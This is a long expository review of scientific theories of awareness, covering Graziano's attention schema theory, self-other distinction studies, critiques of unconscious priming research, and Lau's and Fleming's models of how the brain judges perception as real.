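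To test whether awareness depends on the self-other distinction, researchers would need to find one without the other. They could record the brain's responses to an infant's own touch and to somebody else's during deep sleep. If the responses still differed, the distinction wouldn't be enough for awareness. If a very premature baby showed signs of awareness but its brain didn't distinguish the touches, that would suggest the distinction isn't necessary. Behaviour would be a bad test here, since many premature babies are too weak to turn their heads.

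An early date for awareness also challenges theories based on learning. Bennett's first-order self has to be learned, and a fetus could perhaps learn it by touching its own face. Edelman's loop needs a memory of which things in the world have been good or bad for the body. A fetus has much less opportunity to learn that, because food and oxygen arrive without it having to look for them. Edelman could reply that newborns become aware only after some days or weeks of being hungry and fed. The evidence doesn't yet rule this out, because the evidence for awareness is much stronger at five months than at birth.

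## Is awareness a category the brain applies to itself and to other people?

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano asks why people are so sure that they are aware, whereas most of the theories so far look for a process that makes a brain aware. In his attention schema theory, the brain keeps a rough description of its own attention, and people call what it describes "awareness". The brain applies the same description to other people. If he is right, awareness is itself a category, and the self-other distinction determines whose awareness the brain is describing.

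### A sketch of attention

Graziano uses "attention" to mean a physical process in which signals in the brain compete. The winning signal gets stronger while the others get weaker, so it has more influence on memory and action. Someone looking at a pile of change may attend to a dime because it glints or because they need one. Graziano and Webb (2014), in *A Mechanistic Theory of Consciousness*, guess that attention evolved between 600 and 520 million years ago, because hydras seem to lack it while crabs, flies and birds have it.

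A model makes a complicated process easier to control. A general keeps track of an army with plastic soldiers on a map, and the brain keeps track of the arms and legs with a "body schema". The schema includes the position of each limb but not how muscles attach to bone. An alien who could read the schema but never examine a body would conclude that human limbs move by magic.

Graziano thinks the brain models its attention in the same sketchy way. The model has to represent what attention is on and what tends to follow, such as remembering the thing or acting on it, but it can leave out neurons and competing signals. The resulting model describes something inside the body that takes hold of objects without any physical means. According to the theory, people are reporting this description when they say they are aware of something.

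In *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, Graziano and Webb make the argument by designing a robot that looks at an apple. They give it one model at a time and imagine questioning it.

| What the robot has | What it can now answer | What it still can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the apple, and a way to search it and reply | What's there? | Are you aware of the apple? |
| A model of itself as well | Tell us about yourself | What is the mental relationship between you and the apple? |
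| A model of its attention as well | What is that relationship? | How does that relationship physically work? |

With all three models, the robot replies that it has a "mental possession" of the apple, and that this possession is inside it but has no physical properties it can describe. If its makers ask whether it is just a machine reading out its models, it denies having any, because nothing in the models identifies them as models. The makers know why it gives these answers, and they could equally have built it to insist on an absurd claim about itself.

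The robot talks only so that its makers can question it. Graziano and Webb think something more like a rat could have the same models without language or introspection.

Graziano (2022) says he wants to explain the property of experience itself, not the changing things that people experience. Yet the robot chapter's answer to how an attention schema generates awareness is that "nothing generates awareness" and the brain merely contains information that describes it as aware. This explains well why people *say* their experience seems non-physical. It explains awareness only if awareness is nothing more than such a description. That position is close to illusionism, though Graziano and Webb prefer to call awareness a caricature because the attention it depicts is real.

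### What happens to attention without awareness?

Under the theory, people can attend to something without being aware of it, since any model can be wrong. The theory also predicts that they will then control their attention badly, much as people struggle to control an arm when the brain has lost track of it.

Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, consider a 2006 experiment by Tsushima and colleagues particularly informative. Participants had to pick out two digits from a stream of letters while dots moved in the background. When 5 per cent of the dots moved together, too few for people to judge the direction, performance on the digits dropped sharply. When 20 per cent moved together, the dots had no detectable effect, apparently because people could suppress the motion only when they could see it. Dimming the dots made the motion harder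 to see, and performance then dropped when a higher percentage of the dots moved together.

In another experiment in 1997, McCormick told participants that a target would usually appear on the opposite side from a brief cue. When they saw the cue, they identified targets faster on the opposite side. When they missed it, they were faster on the side where the cue had been. The missed cue had still drawn their attention, but they couldn't use it to shift their attention to the opposite side.

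Both results fit Graziano's prediction, but they have another explanation. A cue that people notice may also leave a stronger signal in the brain, and that signal may itself make control possible. Thorat and Chopra point out that awareness and control could then appear together without one producing the other.

Graziano's group tried to separate awareness from the amount of attention. As Graziano explains in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018), they tracked people's attention to a stimulus for 590 milliseconds. Attention fluctuated more when people were unaware of the stimulus, although its average level was about the same. In a follow-up with brain scans, they made the same stimulus visible or invisible by changing the timing of a masking image by 50 milliseconds. Awareness was associated with activity in networks that overlap the temporoparietal junction, a region towards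 the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

Morales and colleagues objected that the scanning study measured attention only once, 180 milliseconds after the stimulus, so attention might have differed at other times. Graziano replied that the earlier experiment had already covered the other times, and that differences in attention between participants didn't predict the brain activity. His reply makes it less likely that attention alone explains the result. But people who are aware of a stimulus can also report it and think about it, so the activity may come from those processes rather than from a model of attention.

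### The same description for other people

If Kevin notices a bright red tie in his closet, it may distract him from what he came for, but if he is looking for the tie, he will probably put it on. Someone who wants to predict what he will do therefore needs to know more than where his eyes are pointing. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* quotes Graziano and his colleague Sabine Kastner as arguing that people use the same machinery to work out other people's awareness and their own.

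Some evidence suggests that people have a rich but inaccurate model of other people's attention. In experiments for a Princeton thesis, *Modeling Consciousness Through Attention*, Kimmel (2025) found that people could tell real sequences of attention from artificial ones more often than chance, using only movements that resembled a shifting gaze. Safron describes a study from Graziano's lab in which people appeared to treat someone's gaze as if it pushed on an unstable object. Eyes don't emit a force, so this looks like the kind of physical mistake a rough model would produce.

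If the brain uses the same machinery for itself and for other people, it should represent one's own attention and another person's in the same way. Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021), in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, scanned 32 people as they read short stories in which either "you" or a character called Kevin noticed something or looked for it. They then used a computer program to classify the stories from the brain activity, with guessing expected to be right half the time. Using activity in the left temporoparietal junction, the program identified the kind of attention 52.9 per cent of the time, and whether the story was about "you" or someone else 53.0 per cent of the time. When trained on stories about one person and tested on stories about the other, it identified the kind of attention 51.9 per cent of the time.

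The last figure matters most for Graziano's theory, and it is barely above chance. Guterstam and colleagues had predicted that the brain would represent attention differently for self and other, and looked for an overlap only after finding no such difference. Reading "you notice a tie" in a story also doesn't make anyone see a tie, so the overlap is between thinking about one's own attention and thinking about Kevin's, not between being aware and thinking about Kevin's awareness.

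Other studies differ on how much the region's functions overlap. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues used higher-resolution scans to separate an area for thinking about other minds from one for redirecting attention (*Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, 2009). Igelström, Webb and colleagues also found specialised areas, but one part on the right was active in all five of their social, attention and memory tasks (*Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, 2016). This part may therefore do something more general than model attention.

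Brain stimulation gives better evidence about cause. According to *Self-other control*, disrupting the right temporoparietal junction makes people worse at understanding other minds and at stopping themselves from copying someone's movements. Exciting it makes them better at taking another person's perspective. Graziano adds that damage there can cause neglect, in which people lose awareness of one side of space. The region therefore matters for both awareness and understanding other minds, but it is large enough to contain separate circuits for each.

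### A concept learned by prediction

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's algorithms, has proposed a model similar to Graziano's but with a different origin. A person who is thinking about pencils is more likely to mention pencils, look at one or pick one up. A brain that learns by predicting its own input will therefore predict better if it can represent whether the person is thinking about pencils.

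The cortex has a limited capacity, so nobody can work through health insurance paperwork and ponder the meaning of life at the same time. Byrnes thinks the brain represents this limit as a container with room for one thought at a time, and that this container is the concept of awareness. The thought "this apple is on my mind" puts the apple in the container, whereas "this apple" is only about the apple.

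He uses the same idea to explain intentions. When the thought "standing up is on my mind" is appealing, the person often stands up a moment later. With repetition, the brain learns to expect this sequence and treats it as *deciding* to stand.

Byrnes thinks the concept of awareness is accurate about some things and wrong about others. When someone hears the word "smile", the brain can't identify it from the first sound, yet people tend to recall hearing "smile" from the beginning. Byrnes concludes that there may be no single answer to what they were experiencing a tenth of a second into the word. They may instead have heard an unidentified sound that their memory later replaced.

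Byrnes credits Graziano with helping to clarify his thinking, but he disagrees about where the model comes from. He takes Graziano to mean that evolution built it specifically to help control attention. Byrnes thinks a general learning process produces it during a person's life, much as it would produce a model of a carburettor. An infant could therefore be born with Graziano's attention schema but would have to learn Byrnes's concept.

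If awareness consisted in having the concept of awareness, newborns would have to learn that concept before they could feel hungry. Byrnes avoids this result because he tries to explain how people acquire the concept, not phenomenal consciousness itself. An infant might feel hunger long before it has the concept.

### Did awareness of other people come first?

Some theorists argue that people learned to understand other minds before their own. The philosopher George Herbert Mead thought that people become conscious of themselves by taking other people's attitudes towards them. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran suggested that the ability to model other minds evolved first and was later applied to the self. The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz argues that people first see others as agents, and come to see themselves that way through how others respond to them.

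Frith (2025), in *Sharing the World*, mentions two related proposals. Humphrey's early work linked consciousness to the problems of living in complicated societies, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers suggested that consciousness appeared when people applied mind-reading to themselves. Frith notes that these ideas concern reflective consciousness, which lets people think and talk about their experiences. Mead's account also concerns reflective consciousness, which he distinguished from simply having experiences. Bennett's second-order selves also depend on other minds, but he places feeling earlier, in the first-order self.

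The social claim is therefore a plausible account of self-consciousness but a poor account of awareness, since a baby that is aware at five months has had little chance to work out what its parents think of it.

Frith looks for a social side to awareness that doesn't involve reflection. Like Merker, he thinks people experience a stable world because the brain discounts their own movements. He adds that the brain maps where things are in relation to each other. Because this map stays the same as people move, the world seems to exist independently of them.

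Frith's evidence for a link with awareness comes mainly from a patient known as DF, who isn't blind but has brain damage that prevents her from consciously seeing the shapes of objects. When she picks something up, her hand still adjusts to its shape. She can judge which of two dots is nearer to her finger but has trouble judging which is nearer to a cross. Frith thinks she has lost the map of how things relate to each other but kept the one centred on her own body. This makes it plausible that the first map contributes to conscious perception of shape. It is weaker evidence about awareness in general, since DF is still aware.

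A wall that stops one animal will also stop another. After watching a ball repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach its goal, nine-month-olds are surprised if it still jumps once the obstacle is gone. Someone who watches other people move can therefore correct their own map of the world, and because everybody is mapping the same world, their maps become more alike. This helps people coordinate, and it happens even if nobody thinks about anybody else's mind. People are also better at detecting an object when they believe somebody else is looking at it.

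In Frith's account, awareness of a stable world comes first and makes shared knowledge possible, the reverse of the order that Mead, Ramachandran and Prinz propose. Other people help us improve our map of the world, but so does watching physical events, such as rocks rolling down a hill. Frith accepts that people in solitary confinement don't lose consciousness, although the world may come to seem less real to them.

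### Training people to mix up two minds

The boundary between one's own mind and someone else's is adjustable. Ereira, Dolan and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Agent-specific learning signals for self–other distinction during mentalising*, looked at whether the brain marks a prediction error as belonging to a particular person. They found that it uses different patterns of activity for its own errors and for those it imagines someone else making. A second study tested whether training could change this difference.

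In *Social training reconfigures prediction errors to shape Self-Other boundaries*, Ereira, Hauser and colleagues (2020) had people watch a series of pink and yellow outcomes and estimate the changing odds of each colour. Participants also had to estimate what a partner believed the odds were. The partner missed some outcomes and saw some false ones, which the participant knew were false. Participants saw the same outcome as one partner on 50 per cent of trials, and as another partner on only 12.5 per cent. The next day, they played with both partners again in a scanner, this time seeing the same outcome as each partner on a third of trials.

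The researchers described a participant's learning with an equation. Leaving out a term for forgetting, it is:

new belief = old belief + (learning rate × own error) + (leak × partner's error)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a participant puts the chance of yellow at 0.6 and thinks the partner puts it at 0.3. The partner now sees a false yellow, so the partner's error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The participant knows the yellow is false and should stay at 0.6. If a tenth of the partner's error leaks into the participant's own belief, that belief still rises to 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.67.

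The equation had to include the leak to explain participants' answers for the partner with whom they had shared half the trials, but it worked better without the leak for the other partner. On the second day, participants were also worse at estimating the odds for themselves when they played with the partner from the shared trials, although the two games were now statistically identical.

Brain scans of 40 people showed a matching difference. A computer program could distinguish the brain's patterns for a person's own errors from those for their partner's errors better than chance with the partner who had shared little, but not with the partner who had shared a lot. With the latter, though, a program trained on the person's own errors could predict the partner's. Noisy data could explain why the patterns couldn't be told apart, but not why one could be used to predict the other.

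The training also affected a different task, in which 46 people counted patterns from their own viewpoint or the partner's. They improved with the partner who had shared little and got worse with the other partner. Training may reveal a link between kinds of self-other distinction that Pronizius and colleagues didn't find when they compared people's scores. Oddly, though, the effect appeared even when both viewpoints gave the same answer and participants had no need to keep them apart.

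*How the brain builds a social 'Self'*, a plain-language account of the research, suggests that a movable boundary might explain why two people who spend a lot of time together can start to feel like one person. Ereira and colleagues are more careful, and acknowledge that tracking two sets of odds may not be a social ability.

The experiment moved the boundary between one person's *beliefs* and another's. Everyone in the experiment could see the colours throughout, and nobody measured whether their experience changed as the patterns merged. If awareness depended on keeping these patterns apart, people should be less aware with a close friend than with a stranger, which seems very unlikely. The experiment gives good evidence that the brain learns which person to attribute a belief to, but it doesn't show that this learning makes anyone aware.

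### Can a state become conscious by being recognised as one's own?

A man sees a stranger in a shop window, then realises that he is looking at his own reflection. He can work this out because the stranger raises an arm when he does. But he must already know that *he* is raising his arm. If he had to identify that movement as his own by some further sign, he would need to know that the sign was his, and so on without end. So he must be aware of something as his own without identifying it by a sign.

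The philosopher Dan Zahavi argues against theories in which people become aware of a state by recognising it as theirs. A woman must already be feeling a toothache to recognise it as her own. He concludes that experience involves a minimal self from the start, and that seeing oneself as others do comes later.

One reply is that brains don't recognise things the way people do. Kahl and Kopp's handwriting program can label a pen stroke as its own without experiencing it first. A model of attention could label a toothache as "mine" in the same way, so the theory isn't circular. The drawback of this reply is that such a label needn't come with any feeling.

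Graziano can accept that consequence, because in his theory nobody feels the toothache before the brain describes it as felt. Mead and Prinz can agree with Zahavi, since they set out to explain self-consciousness. Zahavi's objection is strongest against anyone who uses Mead's and Prinz's accounts of self-consciousness to explain the origin of awareness.

Such a theorist also has to explain how a brain could learn about awareness from other people, whose awareness it can't observe. It could infer a hidden cause, as it does when it works out that Kevin is looking for his tie. But a category learned in this way only has to predict behaviour. A brain that applied it to itself would classify itself as being in the state that makes people hold their jaws and call the dentist, but the category wouldn't include the pain.

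### What about animals that live alone?

Birch and colleagues think that octopuses, which live mostly alone, are probably aware. That would be surprising if awareness had begun as a way of understanding companions.

But solitary animals still have to deal with predators, prey and mates. Frith cites an experiment in which red-footed tortoises, a solitary species, quickly learned to get round a barrier by watching a more experienced tortoise. Living alone doesn't make an animal indifferent to what others do, though a tortoise can learn a route from another without any idea that the other is aware of it. A real counterexample would be an animal that feels but never represents another's attention, and researchers have no agreed way to confirm either condition.

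The problem affects the two versions of Graziano's theory differently. In the version he published with Kastner, awareness is social perception applied to oneself, so a solitary animal that feels would count against it. In the 2014 version, the attention schema evolved to help an animal control its own attention and may have taken on social uses later. Graziano and Webb suggest that flies or sea slugs might have a simple attention schema. This version is compatible with awareness in octopuses, but its explanation of how awareness began no longer depends on the self-other distinction.

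## What separates conscious from unconscious categorising?

Something that people don't notice can still draw their attention, as McCormick's missed cues did. If people can also categorise things they aren't aware of, categorising isn't enough for awareness. Psychologists usually test this by showing people words, numbers or pictures that have been made very hard to see.

### Numbers that people don't report seeing

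In 1998 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others asked people to press one button for numbers above five and another for numbers below it. Before each number, another number, called a "prime", flashed up for a few hundredths of a second between two strings of random letters. People reported seeing the letters and the later number, but nothing in between. They still answered 24 milliseconds faster when the prime was on the same side of five as the visible number, according to *The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2003). Scans and electrical recordings showed the brain starting to prepare whichever hand would have been right for the prime.

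The brain had apparently categorised the prime as "larger than five" or "smaller than five". It then connected that category with a hand. This connection can't have been inborn, because the experimenters swapped which hand went with which category halfway through.

A simpler explanation is that participants learned to connect particular shapes with particular buttons, since the same few numbers appeared repeatedly as primes and in plain view. Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald showed that this can happen. After people had sorted visible words such as "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant, the hidden word "smile" also pushed them towards "unpleasant", apparently because it combines parts of both.

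Later experiments made this explanation less likely for numbers. Dehaene found that primes also worked when participants had never seen or responded to them as visible numbers. Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues, in *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing*, got the same result when people compared two-digit numbers with 55. People also responded faster to a visible 9 after a hidden 9 than after a hidden 6, although both primes call for the same button. This advantage was just as large when the prime was the word "nine", and people were faster the closer the prime and target were in quantity. These results are hard to explain without some processing of quantity, though Dehaene mentions one failed attempt to replicate the effect with new numbers.

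The brain treats words in a similar way. When the prime and the visible word were the same, part of the left visual cortex responded less to the visible word, even if only one of them was in capitals. This was true of letters such as "A" and "a", which look quite different. The region was treating different shapes as equivalent, which is what Barrett and Miller mean by categorising.

Unconscious categorising isn't fully automatic. The number effect disappeared when participants couldn't predict when the numbers would appear, and Dehaene concludes that the effect depends on attention.

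### Blindsight and suppressed pictures

When a researcher asks people with blindsight to guess whether a shape in the blind field is an X or an O, some are right far more often than they would be by chance. They respond in the same way to the same kind of shape, so by Harnad's definition they are categorising it.

Some patients with blindsight may have an experience so faint, or so unlike ordinary sight, that they don't call it seeing. Their blindsight would then be very poor conscious vision. Counting correct guesses can't rule this out, because either a faint experience or an unconscious signal could produce them.

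Researchers can hide a picture from people with undamaged vision for several seconds by showing it to one eye while flashing bright patterns at the other. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) lists claims, based on this and similar methods, that people can unconsciously do arithmetic, combine the meanings of words, and relate objects to the scenes around them. If these reports were right, hardly any categorising would need awareness.

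Many of the reported findings did not replicate with new participants. Liad Mudrik, who co-wrote the paper, worked on both the original study of objects in scenes and a later, failed attempt to replicate it. Other evidence comes from timing how soon people become aware of a suppressed picture. Most people detect an upright face sooner than an upside-down one, although some detect the upside-down face sooner. This could mean that the brain recognised the face before the person saw it, or only that people identify upright faces more easily once they start to see them.

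### Were the participants really unaware?

The usual evidence for unconscious categorising is that participants guess a prime's category at about chance level, yet the prime clearly affects how fast they respond to the visible target. Researchers conclude that the brain processes more information about the prime than the person can report. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, argue that this conclusion depends on a statistical mistake.

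They explain it with the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh slightly more than girls on average, but the overlap is so large that even an ideal guesser who knew only a baby's weight would get its sex right about 55 per cent of the time. That looks close to ignorance. Now suppose that somebody averages the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys. The averages differ by only a quarter of a standard deviation, but the difference is many times larger than its standard error:

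0.25 ÷ √(1/3,000 + 1/3,000) ≈ 9.7

The guesser seems to know nothing, even though the guesses depend on the same weights as the seemingly decisive averages. Similarly, priming studies often compare single guesses with reaction times averaged over thousands of trials. To show that the reaction times contain more information than the guesses, researchers would have to guess each prime's category from its reaction time and compare those guesses with the participant's.

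Such a comparison was possible for a 2014 study that claimed people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants judged whether suspects were lying and were right 49.6 per cent of the time. They also sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" faster when a hidden picture of a matching suspect came first. But when other researchers used the reaction times to work out which suspects had lied, they were right only 50.6 per cent of the time, which wasn't significantly better than the participants' own judgements. Meyen and colleagues also repeated the behavioural part of the 1998 number experiment and found no evidence that reaction times contained more information about the primes than people's guesses did.

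Selecting participants after the experiment causes a different problem. When a group does better than chance at identifying the primes, researchers sometimes analyse only the people who didn't. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warns that some of these people were just unlucky in the awareness test. Suppose that a group guesses correctly 58 per cent of the time on average, and that half the variation in people's scores is luck. For someone who scored 50 per cent, the best estimate of their real ability is:

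58 + 0.5 × (50 − 58) = 54 per cent

A researcher who treats this person as unaware will mistake some conscious perception for unconscious perception. Short awareness tests make the problem worse because luck affects their scores more. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* proposes two tests that better detect awareness in a group as a whole.

The brain-scan evidence has also held up poorly. Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, reanalysed 80 experimental conditions from 16 studies that had claimed unconscious processing. Only eight conditions showed more information about the stimulus in brain activity than in participants' answers, even though the team had picked each study's most promising results and made assumptions that favoured finding an effect. However, they had to estimate one important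 quantity from a single dataset, and failing to find an effect in noisy scans doesn't show that there was none.

Unconscious effects might also go unnoticed because they differ from person to person. If a prime speeds up half the participants and slows down the rest, the average effect can be zero. Yaron and colleagues looked for such hidden effects in 26 null results from eight studies and found none. This makes it more likely that those particular effects don't exist, but it is weak evidence about number priming, because the analysis covered only null results.

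### What survives the criticism?

The number effect isn't in much doubt. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* describes it as very robust and notes that many laboratories have observed it. Researchers disagree about whether people were unaware of the primes, and the answer depends on how awareness is measured.

Meyen and colleagues' method compares priming with correct guesses, but someone might guess correctly because of an unconscious signal. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024) argue in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* that this happens. Primes that people rated as invisible affected only their fast responses, while primes they saw affected slow responses as well. This suggests that the "invisible" primes weren't simply faint conscious ones. If Micher and colleagues are right, a score above chance doesn't prove awareness,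 so researchers shouldn't require priming to reveal more than guessing does.

Treating every correct guess as a sign of awareness would also rule out blindsight, and an experimental method shouldn't settle in advance whether anyone has it. Streicher and colleagues' reanalysis isn't evidence against blindsight either, because they left out studies of patients.

If glimpses of the primes cause the effect, people who see them better would be expected to show more priming. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* reports an experiment by Kiefer with hidden words in which the people who were worst at identifying the words showed more priming, though some of the lowest scores may have come from people who consistently gave the opposite answer.

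The brain can probably categorise simple, familiar things such as digits without the person being aware of them. The evidence that it can unconsciously work out the meaning of a whole scene is poor. The claim for unconscious categorising is therefore more modest than it was twenty years ago, but a theorist who thinks categorising is sufficient for awareness would still have to reject it.

### Correcting a hand without knowing it

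The brain also uses information about the body's own movements without the person noticing. In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998), people drew a line straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed the line on a computer screen. In some trials the computer made the line veer left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. Participants moved their hands the other way, so that the line looked straight.

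After each trial, the participants said which way they thought their hand had gone. They greatly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the thirteen misjudged the direction. In a second session, they closed their eyes and drew the direction instead, but did no better. This makes it unlikely that they knew the answer and just had trouble putting it into words.

*Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* reports a similar result from a tracking task. When the experimenters rotated the display by 20 degrees, participants made more errors and changed how they moved, but didn't notice the rotation. They did notice a rotation of 60 degrees. Only the 60-degree rotation left an after-effect when the experimenters removed it partway through.

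These experiments are good evidence that people can control a movement without being aware of exactly what they are doing, but weaker evidence of an unconscious self/non-self distinction. Someone can straighten a line by watching it drift and pushing the other way, and the brain need not work out whether the hand or the computer caused the drift. Participants were also aware of the line and knew that they were drawing it, but were unaware of the correction. Still, the result fits Merker's view that the brain deals with the effects of the body's own movements unconsciously.

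If these findings hold, neither capacity is sufficient for awareness, but either could still be necessary. Even if the brain can categorise a number without awareness, it may be impossible to be aware of a number without categorising it. A defender of the larger theory can accept the experiments and argue that awareness requires the brain to make a further classification.

### Classifying the brain's own activity

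A neuron in the visual cortex may fire because something is there, because the person is imagining it, or because of random noise. In his theory of perceptual reality monitoring, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposes that a separate mechanism distinguishes between these causes. On this view, a person consciously sees an apple when the visual cortex represents an apple and the mechanism classifies that activity as a signal from the world. If the mechanism classifies the activity as noise, the person does not consciously see an apple, although the activity can still influence what they do.

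This would explain number priming. The brain categorises the prime as larger than five and starts preparing a hand to respond, but the signal is so brief that the monitor classifies it as noise. The theory also combines the two capacities that Edelman started with, because the monitor categorises the brain's activity partly by whether the brain produced it.

*The Generative Adversarial Brain* suggests that such a mechanism would help the brain learn. The idea comes from a kind of computer program in which one network generates pictures while another learns to tell them from real photographs. The benefit to learning is a plausible reason for a monitor to have evolved. But the second network also sorts real input from generated input, and nobody takes this to mean it is aware of the photographs. Lau therefore needs something more than successful sorting, such as a particular connection between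 the monitor and the rest of the brain.

Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, proposes that the brain answers a simpler question, whether anything is there at all. His model has two levels. The lower level represents what the thing might be, such as an apple or an orange. The upper level represents only "present" or "absent", and computes the probability of each from the lower level's input. In this model, becoming aware of an apple means concluding that something is present as well as identifying it.

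The two answers differ in an important way, because there are many ways for something to be present but only one way for nothing to be there. Suppose that the brain initially gives "absent" a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half equally between an apple, an orange, a pear and a plum, so that each gets 1/8. The amount by which the lower level's beliefs change when it becomes certain of an answer is:

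- Apple: log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits
- Nothing: log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit

At the upper level, "present" and "absent" both start with a probability of 1/2, so either answer means a change of 1 bit. Fleming thinks this explains the "ignitions" that the global neuronal workspace theory predicts. The brain may be more active when people see something because it has more beliefs to revise, not because it is sharing the content widely.

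The two theories make different predictions about seeing nothing. In the workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should stay quiet if no stimulus enters the workspace. Fleming expects it to be active whenever someone decides that nothing is there. Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder trained monkeys to report whether a faint shape was present or absent, and found separate prefrontal neurons for the two decisions, which responded about equally strongly. This supports Fleming, although the monkeys had to report absence as well as presence, so the neurons may have been involved in choosing an answer rather than in awareness.

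The model can also use information about the body. For example, someone in a dark room might hear that there may have been a faint flash. If her eyes were closed, she can be sure that she didn't see it, even if her visual cortex was in exactly the same state as it would have been with her eyes open. Her brain uses the position of her eyelids to judge how reliable the visual signal is.

Blindsight would occur if the upper level failed while the lower level kept working. Fleming predicts that researchers could cause something like it by disrupting the upper level, probably in the prefrontal or parietal cortex. But he adds that it wouldn't be surprising if this failed, since other parts of the network might take over. This caveat is anatomically reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute.

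Fleming's stated aim is to explain how people *report* awareness, which is closer to what Block calls access consciousness. He also considers a stronger reading, in which the upper level is necessary for awareness itself, though perhaps not sufficient. He thinks that learning a general category of "present" may take a long time and be rare among cognitive systems. If so, awareness in a five-month-old, let alone a bee, would be hard to explain on the stronger reading. A defender could answer that a much cruder version of the category is enough, but would have to show that infants have that version.

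### When does an imagined pattern seem real?

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. They all mistook the pictures for their own imagination. One explanation is that the brain discounts whatever it intends to imagine, much as a fly discounts the effects of its own turning.

Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming tested this in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, using an online experiment with 272 people. Participants looked at flickering noise and imagined a set of stripes tilted to the left or right. They did this ten times, and on the tenth, faint real stripes gradually appeared without warning, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. Participants rated how vivid their imagery had been and then said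 whether there had been any stripes on the screen.

In the group whose imagined pattern matched the stripes, 41 per cent said the stripes were real, compared with 25 per cent in the other group. If the brain discounted imagined patterns, the matching group should have been less likely to notice the stripes. Within that group, people who thought the stripes were real also rated their imagery as more vivid, at 3.1 on a five-point scale against 2.2 for the rest. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain adds imagined and perceived signals together and judges the total to be real if it crosses a threshold.

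The threshold in their model is 2.5. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman's imagery normally has a strength of 1.8 and that faint real stripes add 1.0.

| What happens | Strongest total for one tilt | Her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| She imagines stripes, and the screen shows only noise | 1.8 | Imagined (correct) |
| Real stripes appear with the same tilt | 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 | Real (correct) |
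| Real stripes appear with the other tilt | 1.8, because the signals don't add up | Imagined (she misses the real ones) |
| She imagines unusually vividly, and the screen shows only noise | 2.7 | Real (mistaken) |

If her brain subtracted the imagined signal from the real one, the second row would come to 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8, and she would miss the stripes. In the full model, random noise also raises or lowers each total, so she would sometimes give a different answer.

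People do make the mistake described in the last row. In a second experiment, 339 people imagined stripes and nothing appeared, but about 40 said real stripes had been there. Their imagery on that trial was more vivid than other people's (2.8 against 2.3). This result also answers the objection that participants in the first experiment had mistakenly rated the real stripes instead of their imagery.

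The researchers had to exclude many people, including 128 of the 400 in the first experiment, most of whom couldn't reliably tell the two tilts apart. The two experiments still give fairly good evidence that imagery and perception share a signal. They also suggest that the brain doesn't separate imagery from perception the way it separates its own movements from outside events. Dijkstra and Fleming think it may not need to, because imagery is usually weak, whereas one's own voice sounds as strong as anybody else's.

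In 2025 Dijkstra and others looked for the signal in the brain. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*, 26 people lay in a scanner and looked for faint diagonal lines while imagining lines with the same or opposite tilt. The faint lines were present half the time. Barnett et al., who later reused the data, list 24 people with 384 trials each. Participants were again more likely to report lines when they were imagining matching ones, even if the screen showed only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region that helps people recognise objects and faces, predicted whether they would call the lines real. When this activity rose, so did activity in the anterior insula, towards the front of the brain. The researchers suggest that the insula determines whether the signal has crossed the threshold.

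Lau welcomed the result. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) describes higher brain regions as monitoring specific signals in the fusiform gyrus. But the scans show only that the activity correlates with the judgement. Dijkstra told Scientific American (*How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*) that her group plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to find out whether this makes things seem more or less real. People imagining lines may also be more likely to answer "yes" regardless of what they experience, although that wouldn't explain why matching real lines made their imagery more vivid.

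Strength probably isn't the whole explanation. Dijkstra and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that the brain weighs several clues. *Imagery* argues that people can vividly imagine impossible things, contrary to the philosopher David Hume's view that vivid appearances seem real and faint ones imaginary.

This leaves open whether Lau is right that the brain has a dedicated signal for reality, separate from vividness. His supporters and Fleming's are testing this together. In *How does your brain know what's real?* (2026), Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues searched two existing sets of brain scans for regions whose activity differs between perception and imagination, regardless of what the person sees or imagines. They found candidates in the prefrontal, parietal and occipital cortex. Activity could also differ because imagining takes more effort, so researchers now have regions to investigate,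 but the result doesn't yet favour Lau's theory.

### Vivid imagery and dreams

Imagery is a problem for any theory that equates awareness with judging something to be real. Someone who pictures a couch turning in a doorway knows that the couch isn't there, but still experiences the image. In Dijkstra and Fleming's experiments, people who correctly judged their stripes to be imaginary still rated their vividness at 2.3 on average, on a scale where 1 meant "not vivid at all". They were aware of something that hadn't crossed the reality threshold, so crossing it can't be what makes a state conscious.

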